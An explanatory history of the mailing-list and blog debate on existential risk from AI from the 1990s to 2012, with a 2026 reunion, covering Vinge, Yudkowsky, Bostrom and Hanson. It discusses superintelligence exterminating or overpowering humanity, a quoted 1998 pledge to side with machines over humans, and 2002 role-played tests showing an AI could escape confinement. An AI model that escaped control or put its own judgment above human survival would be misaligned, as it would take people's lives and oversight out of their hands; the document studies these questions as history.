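# The early online debate on existential risk from AI and the biases in judging it

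## Where did the debate take place, and what must a reader know to follow it?

The early online debate on existential risk from AI took place on a handful of mailing lists and, later, two blogs, between the mid-1990s and about 2012. Programmers, cryptographers, economists, philosophers and students argued about whether machines more intelligent than humans could end humanity, what anyone could do about it, and whether people can reason clearly about such a question. At the start, almost none of them were paid to think about it. A few later founded the first organisations that paid people to do so. Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *a double feature on the extropians*, read through the surviving messages and was repeatedly surprised by how much of the present-day discussion of AI was already there in 1996.

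### The lists and the blogs

The debate's first venue was the Extropians email list. The Extropians were a circle of futurists, centred in California around the philosopher Max More, who held a form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow the limits of the human body and mind. They meant "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, and *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) defines it by a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. According to *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), More and a friend who signed himself T. O. Morrow published fifty copies of the first issue of a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988. The email list followed in 1991.

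The Extropians mailing list almost went silent in the mid-1990s. In *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists*, Timothy May (1996) recalled that for most of 1993 it had more posts each day than the Cypherpunks, a busy list on cryptography and privacy. Members complained about the noise, and the managers tried rating posters and their posts, and even limiting how much each person could write. May thought these measures did more harm than the noise, and he left by early 1994. The list had 24 messages in the twelve days from 23 May to 3 June of that year, according to statistics that Wilson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks. By January 1996, May was hearing from others that it had less than one message a day.

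The revival in July 1996 brought a new server and a public archive. More (1996) then reposted the group's principles, *The Extropian Principles*, because many newer subscribers might never have read them. In March 2026 a programmer released a browsable copy of the archive. The announcement, *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, gives its size as about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 authors over about eight years, or roughly 45 messages a day. When the old list ran into technical trouble, its members rebuilt it on another platform as extropy-chat. Including the extropy-chat messages, the copy holds 256,000 messages over twenty years, though many of the added ones were written after the period that matters here.

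Some members wanted less talk. In April 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then nineteen, announced a smaller list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence as fast as possible. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) passed on three complaints about the Extropians: they said too little about what to do now, the people talking lacked the means to do anything, and there were too many poor posts. He approved each new member himself and hoped to attract "Internet tycoons". He allowed only brief mentions of philosophy, ethics, morality, or whether a future was desirable in principle. This rule looks odd in hindsight because, by Goertzel's account, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) grew out of discussions on this list.

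The SL4 list, which Yudkowsky started in 2000, allowed more discussion but still restricted it. The name is short for "shock level four", the top of his scale for how strange a future a person could contemplate calmly. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and its moderators preferred advanced subjects to a rehash of the basics. Even the more relaxed SL4 chat room was only "sometimes newbie-friendly". Readers of the SL4 archive can therefore expect to find few people who doubted that superintelligence was possible at all, since most of them would probably have stayed away or had moderators step in.

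Two related discussion lists drew on the same people. One belonged to the World Transhumanist Association, which Nick Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded in 1998 because they wanted a more academically respectable transhumanism than the Extropians usually offered. Goertzel ran the other, whose members mostly wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across many fields instead of one.

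The debate then moved to blogs. Robin Hanson started Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky as the other main writer, and in February 2009 Yudkowsky's posts became the starting material for a separate community site, LessWrong. This move changed how people wrote. A mailing list delivers every reply to every subscriber, and a thread stops when people get tired of it. On the blogs, authors published finished essays that anyone could read without subscribing, and LessWrong readers could also vote posts and comments up or down. By 2011 SL4 was so quiet that one subscriber proposed closing it, and he estimated that LessWrong was about a thousand times as active. Many people moved from one venue to the next. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* shows a typical path, with the cryptographer on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008 and on LessWrong from 2009.

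### Who took part, and what they took for granted

Yudkowsky is the central figure, a self-taught writer born in 1979 who joined the Extropians as a teenager. Hanson, twenty years older, became his most persistent opponent. He had studied physics and worked on AI for Lockheed and NASA before becoming an economist at George Mason University. Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, came to the list in the mid-1990s. Anders Sandberg, also Swedish, later worked with him at Oxford. Hal Finney, a cryptographer, helped with the early development of the encryption program PGP and many years later received the first Bitcoin payment. Goertzel designed AI systems. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, published *Super-Intelligent Machines* in 2002 and disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to make such machines safe. Brian Atkins wrote less than the others, but he and Sabine Stoeckel, whom he later married, funded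 the founding of SIAI.

Better-known names hovered around the edges, among them the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Most of the early participants assumed that technology would soon transform human life, mainly for the better, and that governments would mainly get in the way. Goertzel called this combination "libertarian transhumanism" and reported that the vast majority of Extropians wanted to abolish government altogether or nearly so. He was not neutral, since he disliked the politics and a good part of his essay concerns a friend from the group, Sasha Chislenko, who had killed himself that summer. But Giulio Prisco, a proud member since the 1990s, agrees with him. In Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, Prisco describes a strong libertarian stance in the early years and suspects that many hard-core members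 found the official principles watered down. The signature on Yudkowsky's messages in June 1999 also included the words "Voting for Libertarians".

The optimism could be extreme. Goertzel quotes Moravec, who told the writer Mark Dery in 1993 that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket" and that what remained was what mattered in the long run. Goertzel adds that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and More spoke of a benevolent future superman. Still, anyone who starts from these premises will see little reason to stop a dangerous technology or put it under public control, the two obvious responses. This helps explain much of what the debaters later proposed.

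### The vocabulary

A superintelligence is a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A system that outdid the best physicists, novelists and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster would not, because it can only play chess. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) points out that Bostrom deliberately left open how anyone would make a superintelligence, so a scanned and improved human brain could count as well as a computer program.

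People on the lists used "singularity" for the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence appears and, they believed, ordinary prediction fails. An economist who can project the price of computing twenty years ahead with some confidence still cannot work out what a mind cleverer than hers will invent with that computing. Burden and colleagues trace a looser sense, technological progress too fast to comprehend, to the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s. The word caught on after a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a novelist and computer scientist. Members of the Extropians list discussed his version at length in September 1998, and *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves a selection of that exchange.

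An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically reducing humanity's potential. An asteroid impact that killed everyone is a clear example. A worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would also count, even if billions of people lived under it. A war that killed a hundred million people would not count if civilisation recovered. Bostrom popularised the term in a 2002 paper, so a search for the phrase in messages from the 1990s will probably miss most of their discussion of the subject.

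Friendly AI, usually with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's name for an AI built so that its goals stay good for humans as it grows more capable. Suppose a hospital hands its planning to a program that can rewrite its own code. The program is Friendly if it still works for the patients' good when it has become a thousand times more capable than the people who wrote it. A program that ends up working only to shorten the waiting list is not Friendly, even if it is polite.

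The remaining two terms come from psychology. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good quick answer, and a bias is a systematic error of judgment, often one that a heuristic produces. For example, people may judge how common a cause of death is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, but newspapers report plane crashes and seldom report diabetes, so people tend to err in the same direction, thinking crashes more common than they are. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the experimental study of such errors, known as the heuristics and biases programme. This research mattered to the debaters because nobody has ever observed a superintelligence, so they had to rely on judgment instead of a track record. One of Yudkowsky's two draft chapters of June 2006 for a book on global catastrophes is entirely about the ways in which judgment goes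 wrong.

### How far to trust the record

Most of the evidence for this history consists of emails. People wrote them quickly, often at night, to an audience they knew, and they exaggerated and joked. The largest gap in the record is the list's early years. Yudkowsky, though a very active member, had believed that the list began in 1996. In June 1999 another member told him that it was older than its archive, that only paying members could read it in the early days, and that nobody had archived those years. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) replied largely in capitals, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria, and said he would have to shoot the man. Readers should not take such a message as a considered position, and the same caution applies to messages in which the joke is harder to spot.

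Tim Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, explained why the early period is missing. Members had needed an author's permission to forward a post, so anyone publishing the old messages would have to ask "a ton of people" or take the blame for not asking. He also suspected a secret behind the policy. More (1996), in *Re: History/archive of list*, denied that there was one. He replied that the list had always been private, in part so that people could speak without worrying about their employers, and suggested that old members repost whatever they thought valuable. Some material survives elsewhere, such as the statistics that Wilson passed to the Cypherpunks, but about five years of discussion are gone. The Singularitarian list has a similar gap because Yudkowsky asked its members to treat every post as semi-confidential unless the sender marked it public.

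A smaller gap, of eight months at most, falls in 2003. The old archive still holds a message dated 11 February 2003, Dai (2003), in *Re: Parallel Universes*, and the official extropy-chat archive starts in October of that year. One reader of the 2026 copy put this gap at about a year and a half, which is too long. Dates also need some care, since one folder of the old archive ends with a message dated February 2036, presumably because a clock was set wrong.

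The later histories come mostly from people who were there. More, or someone whose career matches his exactly, wrote in the Roots of Progress newsletter that many ideas which now seem prophetic were under discussion on the list from the early 1990s. He may well be right, but the claim rests on memory because nobody archived the list in those years. Prisco writes as a member and Goertzel as a critical acquaintance. Burden and colleagues were less close to the debate, but they built their chapter around published works, and for the 2000s chiefly around Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so it leaves out the many people who argued with those two. They do report that Yudkowsky has since said he considers most of what he wrote before 2002 obsolete, so readers of the archive need to check the date of anything he wrote.

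### From the lists to the institutes

SIAI began as an attempt to build a superintelligence. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the institute's official purpose from its tax filings as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", wording that stayed in use until 2006. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied the long-term prospects of humanity more broadly, with AI as one danger among several. The mailing lists remained in use after the institutes were founded. In *Singularity Summit 2008 open for registration*, Joshua Fox (2008) used SL4 to advertise SIAI's third annual conference, whose speakers included Intel's chief technology officer.

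| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More and Morrow publish the first issue of *Extropy* |
| 1991 | The Extropians list opens to members |
| July 1996 | The list's public archive begins |
| 1998 | Bostrom and Pearce found the World Transhumanist Association |
| April 1999 | Yudkowsky opens the Singularitarian list |
| 2000 | Yudkowsky starts SL4; on 27 July he, Atkins and Stoeckel found SIAI |
| October 2003 | The extropy-chat archive begins |
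| 2005 | Bostrom founds the Future of Humanity Institute |
| November 2006 | Hanson starts Overcoming Bias |
| February 2009 | Yudkowsky launches LessWrong |
| January 2013 | SIAI becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |

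## How did AI turn from a hope into a danger?

Most Extropians of the 1990s looked forward to superintelligent machines and hoped to become something like them. Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity*, first written in 1996, shows why some of them were in a hurry. About 150,000 people died every day. Yudkowsky had had enough of this and thought a superintelligence could end it. To anyone who agreed, each day of delay meant that many more deaths.

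Warnings about such machines were already old. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces them to the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 wanted people to destroy every machine before machines could take their place. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that machines would take control at some stage. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines might bring utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Moravec, one of the optimists, conceded in 1988 that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" but wanted to press on because he thought standing still was worse. He argued that a deadly virus or an asteroid would come sooner or later, and that only a large, capable and fast-growing culture could hope to survive it.

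### Could anyone predict what a superhuman mind would do?

In a 1993 essay, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw "an opaque wall across the future" beyond that point. Conversations about the idea tended to wander, so Hanson tried to focus the discussion in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, Minsky, Drexler and Moravec. Thirteen people commented, including Hanson, but none of those four did. In August 1998, Hanson told the Extropians list in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that each comment could run to 1,500 words and that everyone was welcome to join in afterwards. Vinge answered the comments one by one, and the open debate ran from 6 to 20 September.

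Much of the argument concerned the "opaque wall", the idea that nobody can know anything about the world after superintelligence. Bostrom explained that this mattered because, if it were true, nobody could know which present actions would make that world better or worse, and there would be no point in trying to influence it.

Vinge had compared people facing posthumans to goldfish facing people. Hanson thought the comparison failed because goldfish cannot think abstractly. Humans have language, which lets them represent almost any claim, and they have built up sciences of the mind, so they should be able to follow a general account of a far more capable mind, if slowly. Groups also manage to understand things that no single member does. Hanson therefore expected the future to become gradually harder to predict the further ahead people looked, as it always had, and he begged Vinge to give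 up the word "unknowable" because it stopped clever people from thinking any further.

Finney was willing to grant a much wider gap, with posthuman minds as far beyond ours as ours are beyond an insect's. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is a good enough prediction for its purposes. Lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans with equally crude models. Similarly, people might get a few coarse facts about posthumans right while missing nearly all of their mental life. This offers little reassurance, because a butterfly with such a model still can't anticipate a bulldozer.

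The physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that calling something "unpredictable" is a stronger claim than it seems. Predicting an event only requires judging some outcomes more likely than others. Nobody knew for certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole in the 1996 presidential election, but the evidence heavily favoured him. Calling the future after superintelligence fully unpredictable means denying that any evidence bears on it.

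In his replies, Vinge narrowed his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still intuitively favoured the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find something like Hanson's view more plausible. He imagined a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but which had extraordinarily good intuition because of vast unconscious processing.

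This did not satisfy Hanson. His message to the list, *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, had separated the modest claim that a billion more years of technology could produce things we cannot picture from the radical claim that superhuman AI would arrive within decades and then transform everything within a few years. He expected most thoughtful people to accept the first claim but few to accept the second. Yudkowsky offered to defend the radical claim because Vinge was busy, but Hanson thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand in for Vinge's. When Vinge still would not argue for his dates and speeds, Hanson gave up, complaining that the singularity now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhumans.

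Yudkowsky's own comment was the most extreme of the thirteen. He argued that our expectations about life ultimately rest on evolution, everyday physics and the logic of competition between mortals. None of these would survive the singularity, so the question of what life would be like afterwards had no answer. He was still sure that the change would be good, because a superintelligence would be better than us at finding out what is truly right and acting on it. It is hard to hold both views, since he claimed to know that the world after the singularity would be good while claiming to know nothing else about it.

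Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this and distrusted the feeling. He noted that calling something both good and inevitable had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not they were true. He was also more worried than his reputation suggests, and his singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity. He hoped for a soft takeoff, a gradual rise to superintelligence over years or decades, which he thought would be far safer, but he considered a very hard takeoff the most likely outcome. In the worst case he described, two states race to build military superintelligences, each convinced that the first to succeed wins permanently, and both take enormous risks in the final hours.

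I think Hanson, Finney and Bostrom clearly had the stronger argument on predictability, because Vinge really defended only the milder claim. But anyone who can make rough predictions about superintelligence can also predict that it will go badly. Bostrom came close to doing so. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it, so the outcome would depend on those values. He wrote that such a mind could want to turn the universe into park benches, though it was hard to see why anyone would build one that did. He thought a superintelligence could end up with unintended values only if somebody made a serious mistake, and in 1998 he did not dwell on how easy such a mistake might be to make.

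### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In the same discussion, Yudkowsky warned readers that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not to humanity, and that if it came down to "Us or Them" he was with them. He had T-shirts that read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. He also had a practical reason for haste, as he feared wars fought with nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and thought that a quick route to AI would avoid such wars.

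Yudkowsky acknowledged that a superintelligence might take people apart for their atoms, and he accepted this. He wrote that if it exterminated you, it would have reasons so compelling that you would agree with them if you were clever enough. He already recognized that AI could kill everyone, and he later changed his mind because he lost confidence that it would have a good reason to do so.

The doubt was already visible on 7 December 1998, when a list member reserved the right to disagree with whatever morality the superintelligence settled on. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that the Singularity was "a gigantic tidal wave and it does not turn to our wishes". He had once predicted that the Powers, Vinge's word for superintelligences, would be ethical, and was happy with this until he admitted he had no idea what "ethical" meant. Without that word, he had predicted titanic beings whose purpose he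 could not foresee and who had no reason not to flatten anything in their way. He had then added that humans would approve if they were intelligent enough. He also no longer called the Singularity inevitable, since one nuclear war could delay it for hundreds of years.

But his advice stayed the same. He wrote that slowing progress would get everyone killed, and that trying to coerce the Singularity would "put us in hell". In July 2000 he co-founded SIAI to build AI.

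Yudkowsky's change of course began with a side project. In April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, he reminded the list that he had taken "a bit of time off" from his main design paper the previous September to write a small additional one. That paper had grown to 740 kilobytes, while the rest of the design came to 360. In autobiographical posts on Overcoming Bias in September and October 2008, he explained that when he started it, he still believed a superintelligence would find the right morality for itself, but he wanted a fallback in case there was none to find. By his own account, he then gave up the old belief gradually, so that he never had to admit to one large mistake.

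The finished version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), appeared on 15 June 2001. It says that both success and failure could have unlimited consequences, and that what is at stake is "simply, the future of humanity". It also says that safeguards must not depend on the AI being too limited to get round them or on it believing something false, because such measures would fail in the long run, and that designers should assume they cannot restrain the AI by force. Safety therefore has to depend on the AI's goals. Less than three years earlier, Yudkowsky had called it a hideously bad idea to impose arbitrary goals on an AI. He had wanted it to hold only goals that logic supported, starting with the pursuit of higher intelligence, and to work out the ultimate good from there.

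*Creating Friendly AI* still belongs to the hopeful period in its views on policy. Its headings give minus signs to regulation and relinquishment, and a plus sign only to selective support for the right projects. Relinquishment meant giving up dangerous research, a proposal the computer scientist Bill Joy had made famous the year before. Yudkowsky now thought that a badly made AI could ruin everything, and he concluded that careful people should make one first. In 2002 he also used role-played tests on SL4 to argue that nobody should rely on keeping a dangerous AI confined.

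In the years after that, he gave up his earlier plans. In one of the 2008 posts, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that if he had succeeded, he could have destroyed the world, and his good intentions would not have protected anyone. The only rule that could have saved him was to refuse to go ahead until he positively knew that it was safe. These posts are his account, years later, of how he came to hold the views he now thinks correct, and such accounts tend to make events seem more orderly than they were. The message of December 1998 is better evidence because he wrote it before he knew where the doubt would lead. It also suggests that the doubt was about two years older than the work on Friendly AI.

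### Bostrom names the category

While Yudkowsky was working on the danger from AI, Bostrom was comparing it with other dangers. His paper *Existential Risks*, drafted in 2001 and published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002, set out the definition that covers both extinction and permanently lost potential. He reached it by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how bad they are. A stolen car harms one person, who can recover, and a recession can harm a whole country, which also recovers, but an existential disaster harms everyone permanently.

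He borrowed the names of his four classes from T. S. Eliot's line about how the world ends, and added two of his own.

| Class | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bangs | Intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | Nuclear war; a badly programmed superintelligence |
| Crunches | Humanity survives but can never develop into something greater | Resource depletion; a world government that stops technology for good |
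| Shrieks | A posthuman world arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable | A flawed superintelligence; a takeover by one uploaded mind |
| Whimpers | A posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value | Competition that wears those values away |

AI therefore appears twice. Bostrom placed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and somebody switching off a computer simulation that we live in. He ranked the bangs roughly by how probable he thought they were, but said the order was meant more to provoke discussion than to make firm claims. He gave no separate figure for AI, but thought it would be misguided to go below 25% for all existential risks together. That figure was a personal judgment, not a calculation. In the same paper he warned of a "good-story bias" in how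 people pick which disasters to worry about.

He now gave a separate entry to the serious mistake he had mentioned only briefly in 1998. He wrote that a programmer might mistakenly make a subordinate goal a final one, and that the machine would then harm everyone by pursuing it.

Because the second half of Bostrom's definition counts lost potential, a permanent ban on advanced technology would itself be an existential disaster, a "crunch", but a delay that eventually ended would not be, however long and miserable. A reader who does not care whether humanity ever becomes posthuman has little reason to accept this classification, and Bostrom's paper more or less takes that ambition for granted.

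### Is it worth waiting?

There had always been a strong moral argument for developing technology quickly, since people die waiting for it. In *Astronomical Waste*, published in the philosophy journal *Utilitas* in 2003, Bostrom took that argument further than anyone on the lists had, then used it to conclude that reducing existential risk matters more than speed.

He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10^13 stars. An advanced civilisation might get 10^42 computer operations per second from the energy of each star. If simulating one human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, each star could support 10^25 minds, and the whole supercluster 10^38. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 a second. Readers who doubt that a simulated mind is a person can suppose instead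 that each star supports ten billion biological humans. The loss is then 10^23 lives a century, or tens of trillions a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though this looks like an overwhelming argument for speed. The resources will last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts one billion years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth 1% of it, or ten million years. Someone who wants the most good in total should therefore accept a ten-million-year delay in exchange for that cut, and any delay people could actually cause would be far shorter.

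This argument depends on counting people who never come to exist as losses, which many philosophers reject. Bostrom also considered the view that only people already alive count, and agreed that speed then matters much more, because a faster arrival might save some of them from death altogether. Around 2003, some 55 million people died each year out of about 6.3 billion, a little under 0.9%. If superintelligence would end death, then by my own rough estimate a year's delay would lead to about as many deaths among the living, in expectation, as an extra 0.9 percentage points of extinction risk. A ten-year pause would therefore have to cut the risk by about nine percentage points to be worth it. Pausing could well be the right choice if the danger is large, but it is no longer obviously right, and it depends on estimates that nobody in the debate could make with any confidence.

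Delay also doesn't help if it doesn't lower the risk. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also from 2003, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could protect humanity from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect humanity from a superintelligence. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both dangers. Although he also argued that year for putting safety before speed, he concluded that the best course was probably to develop superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

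Max More objected to the precautionary principle, which in a well-known 1998 version calls for protective measures against a threatened harm even when the science is not settled. More thought the principle covered the harms of a new technology but left out the harms of doing without it. He also thought it put the burden of proof on inventors and treated restrictions as harmless. In 2004 he proposed a "proactionary principle" instead. Under it, anyone who wants to restrict a technology should count the opportunities lost, rely on science rather than popular fears, and keep the restriction in proportion to how likely and how large the harm is.

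This complaint is reasonable for most technologies, since people do die when a medicine is delayed, and regulators never see them. It is weaker for AI than More supposed. If the possible harm is extinction, his own demand for proportionality allows severe restrictions even at a fairly low probability. He also relied on people's ability to learn by trial and error, but Bostrom had argued in 2002 that an existential risk removes that ability. The disagreement depends on whether anyone would be able to learn from the first serious mistake with a superintelligence.

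### The reunion of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 four veterans of the list met online to debate the question again: More, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the futurist Natasha Vita-More. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project staged the event without a moderator. The announcement, *AI and Human Change*, described the four as longtime friends and said Yudkowsky was calling for a global halt. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), one of the two fullest accounts, is by a writer who places himself "unapologetically" in the pro-AI camp. The other, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), is an unsigned summary of the recording, so its details need some caution.

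Yudkowsky had moved furthest. In 2001 he had marked regulation with a minus sign, but he now wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would bomb the data centres of a country that broke it. According to Mindplex, he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. He regarded Friendly AI as a failed project. It had assumed that people would build a mind from a clean design they understood, but the industry had built systems whose inner workings even their makers cannot read. Stellar Moments adds that watching how people handled these systems had made him doubt whether people could be trusted even with a transparent one.

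He still expected, as he had with the tidal wave, that no one could steer a superintelligence once it existed. In 1998 he had named surgically enhanced humans as a fallback in case ordinary people could not write an AI. According to Stellar Moments, making humans more intelligent was now the only route that gave him some hope, because many humans start out friendly and one can check whether they remain so. Mindplex calls him sceptical on this point, but it is describing a different set of proposals, which includes merging with AI.

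More's views had hardly changed. He argued that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI might prevent it, so blocking AI would also lead to deaths. He said that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could enforce a ban, and that such a regime would itself be a disaster. In 1998 he had doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence, and he now doubted that large language models would lead to it. He also saw no reason why many AIs with different origins should all turn against people.

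Sandberg defended layers of imperfect safeguards, each covering some of the gaps in the others. This view also goes back to 1998, when he wrote that superintelligence would not appear in isolation and that rival groups and early prototypes would keep any one owner from dominating the rest. But he admitted that the layers would eventually fail, and he worried about people using AI to make biological weapons. Vita-More wanted people to take some account of the machines' own preferences instead of only restraining them.

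Her project's page accuses Yudkowsky of turning a possibility into an inevitability. Vinge had warned him about much the same habit 28 years earlier, when the outcome Yudkowsky treated as inevitable was a good one. According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky told the others that their disagreement was about predictions, not values. He could not have said this in 1998, because he had promised then to take the machines' side.

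## Would a more intelligent machine be a more moral one?

Yudkowsky's early optimism rested on the idea that a superintelligence would be good without anyone having to make it good. In December 1998 members of the Extropians list picked this idea apart in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?" (The Borg are villains in *Star Trek*, a collective that absorbs every species it meets.) Spread over many messages, his argument comes to three premises:

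1. Some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind will find out which acts these are.
3. A mind that finds this out will act on it.

If all three claims are true, a superintelligence will do what is right, and its makers only need to make it intelligent. Philosophers call the first claim moral realism. The third is a form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who fully grasps that an act is right has some motivation to do it.

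### A bet on moral facts

On 2 December Yudkowsky (1998) told another member, Paul Hughes, that he distrusted the goals people are born with, since these had evolved among hunter-gatherers and served genes more than people. He thought human goals might still correspond to something real, just as what people see usually corresponds to real objects. Two days later Finney pointed out that any program that ranks actions counts as a moral system, so there are probably infinitely many, and asked what could single out one as correct. Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know whether a correct one existed. He could see no good reason for an objective morality to exist, but he thought the same was true of an objective reality.

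Yudkowsky acted on the premise anyway, as a bet. He explained to Alejandro Dubrovsky that day that if there are no moral facts, no choice is truly wrong, including the choice to act as if there were some. He could therefore act as if moral facts existed, regardless of how likely that was. Another member had already compared this to Pascal's wager.

Dubrovsky objected that morality might have several answers that depend on the observer, in which case a person could still be in the wrong. Yudkowsky accepted this and changed his wording. Dan Fabulich (1998) raised a stronger objection. He argued that life without moral facts would not be meaningless, because people have aims of their own that give them direction. This defeats the bet, because a mother who cares about her children has a great deal to lose from a machine that may kill them, even if no fact beyond human caring makes their deaths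 wrong. The bet also concerns only how Yudkowsky should behave, and gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would make the same bet.

Fabulich also doubted that a superintelligence would find the moral facts, if there were any, because it would have to judge each new moral rule by the standards it already had, and those might lead it away from the truth. Giving it rules for when to break those standards would not help, because those rules would just be more standards.

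### Bostrom's doubt

Bostrom rejected the premise that knowing what is right motivates someone to do it. On 11 December Bostrom (1998) wrote that he was not claiming there were objective truths in ethics, though if there were, the wrongness of torturing innocent people for a little fun was surely one. He was also willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind could tell good from bad, but he treated whether it would care as a separate question. Some very intelligent people are very wicked, and he saw no level of intelligence above which wickedness becomes impossible. A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that intelligent but wicked people have missed some fact that a better mind would see, but then has to explain how seeing it would change what they want.

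Hughes made a similar point with the Borg, who are far more advanced than humans and have an ethics that contradicts ours. He asked whether Yudkowsky would let them absorb him if they arrived that day. The Borg come from a television series and prove nothing about real minds, but anyone who equates advancement with goodness must explain why beings like them are impossible.

The quarrel with Bostrom had begun on 4 December, when Bostrom imagined that postponing the Singularity by one year would greatly raise everyone's chance of surviving it, and felt sure that waiting would be right. Yudkowsky replied that if waiting was moral, people could rely on the superintelligences to follow the same reasoning. This misses the point of the example, because the delay has to come before any superintelligence exists to decide on it. Yudkowsky added that if morality turned out not to bind superintelligences,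 "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out without trying.

Bostrom wanted people to build strong moral drives into the machine, with a high value on human survival. On 6 December Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that if the programmers defined "human" too rigidly, people might live for billions of years, forbidden to copy their minds into computers or even to relieve their own boredom. He preferred an AI that looked for correct answers. He hoped the errors in its starting point would cancel out, and feared that the errors in an imposed set of values would build up as the AI grew more intelligent. Where the alternative was extermination, he gave coercing an AI about a 1% chance of producing paradise. He also thought it would be immoral to ensure that superintelligences were kind to humans, and compared doing so to torturing children to death.

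Bostrom answered the next day that people should define a moral system that greatly values their survival, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He trusted the machine to work out how its makers meant the system to apply. Asked what would happen if people got the values wrong, he replied, "Then possibly we're fucked." He also suggested a clause that would let humans or their descendants overrule other laws by democratic decision.

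Bostrom would protect human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, simply because people want to survive. He thought Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom, and he would not vote for that. For readers who put morality first, he argued that the universe has resources to spare and that keeping a few humans who refuse to upload would use few of them. If human life later turned out to have great moral value, a superintelligence that had destroyed it would have done something hundreds of times worse than Hitler did.

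This insurance argument works even on someone who accepts all three premises but isn't certain of them, and Yudkowsky was far from certain. Yet his worry about rigid definitions was sound, and a democratic clause does little to address it, because somebody still has to define who counts as human for the vote. Together, the two men had described a hard problem: a superintelligence might not care about people unless somebody made it care, and nobody knew how to write down what it should care about.

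### Externalism

In January 1999, in a thread on subjective morality, Yudkowsky reduced his philosophy, which he called Externalism, to three rules. The first was that what a person should do now is as much a question of fact as the mass of a particle. The second was that nobody knows the answer. The third was that the answer is probably as strange as quantum physics, because human instincts have no influence on it.

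That last rule makes the argument much less reassuring. If the truth about morality is so strange, a superintelligence that obeys it might do something almost everyone would call an atrocity, and humanity could die even if all three premises are true.

One member complained that he knew of no non-circular definition of "objective morality". Yudkowsky proposed "the set of choices made by an SI", his abbreviation for a superintelligence. By that definition a superintelligence is always moral, so calling it moral doesn't help predict its behaviour. He also made a claim that could be false, that superintelligences would all make the same choice, or would at least all reject some choices as wrong. But machines that began with different goals would agree only if reasoning alone can change a mind's goals, which Fabulich had doubted. In another message that month, Yudkowsky built the disputed premise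 about motivation into his definition by describing objective morality as an unknown physical object that motivates superintelligences.

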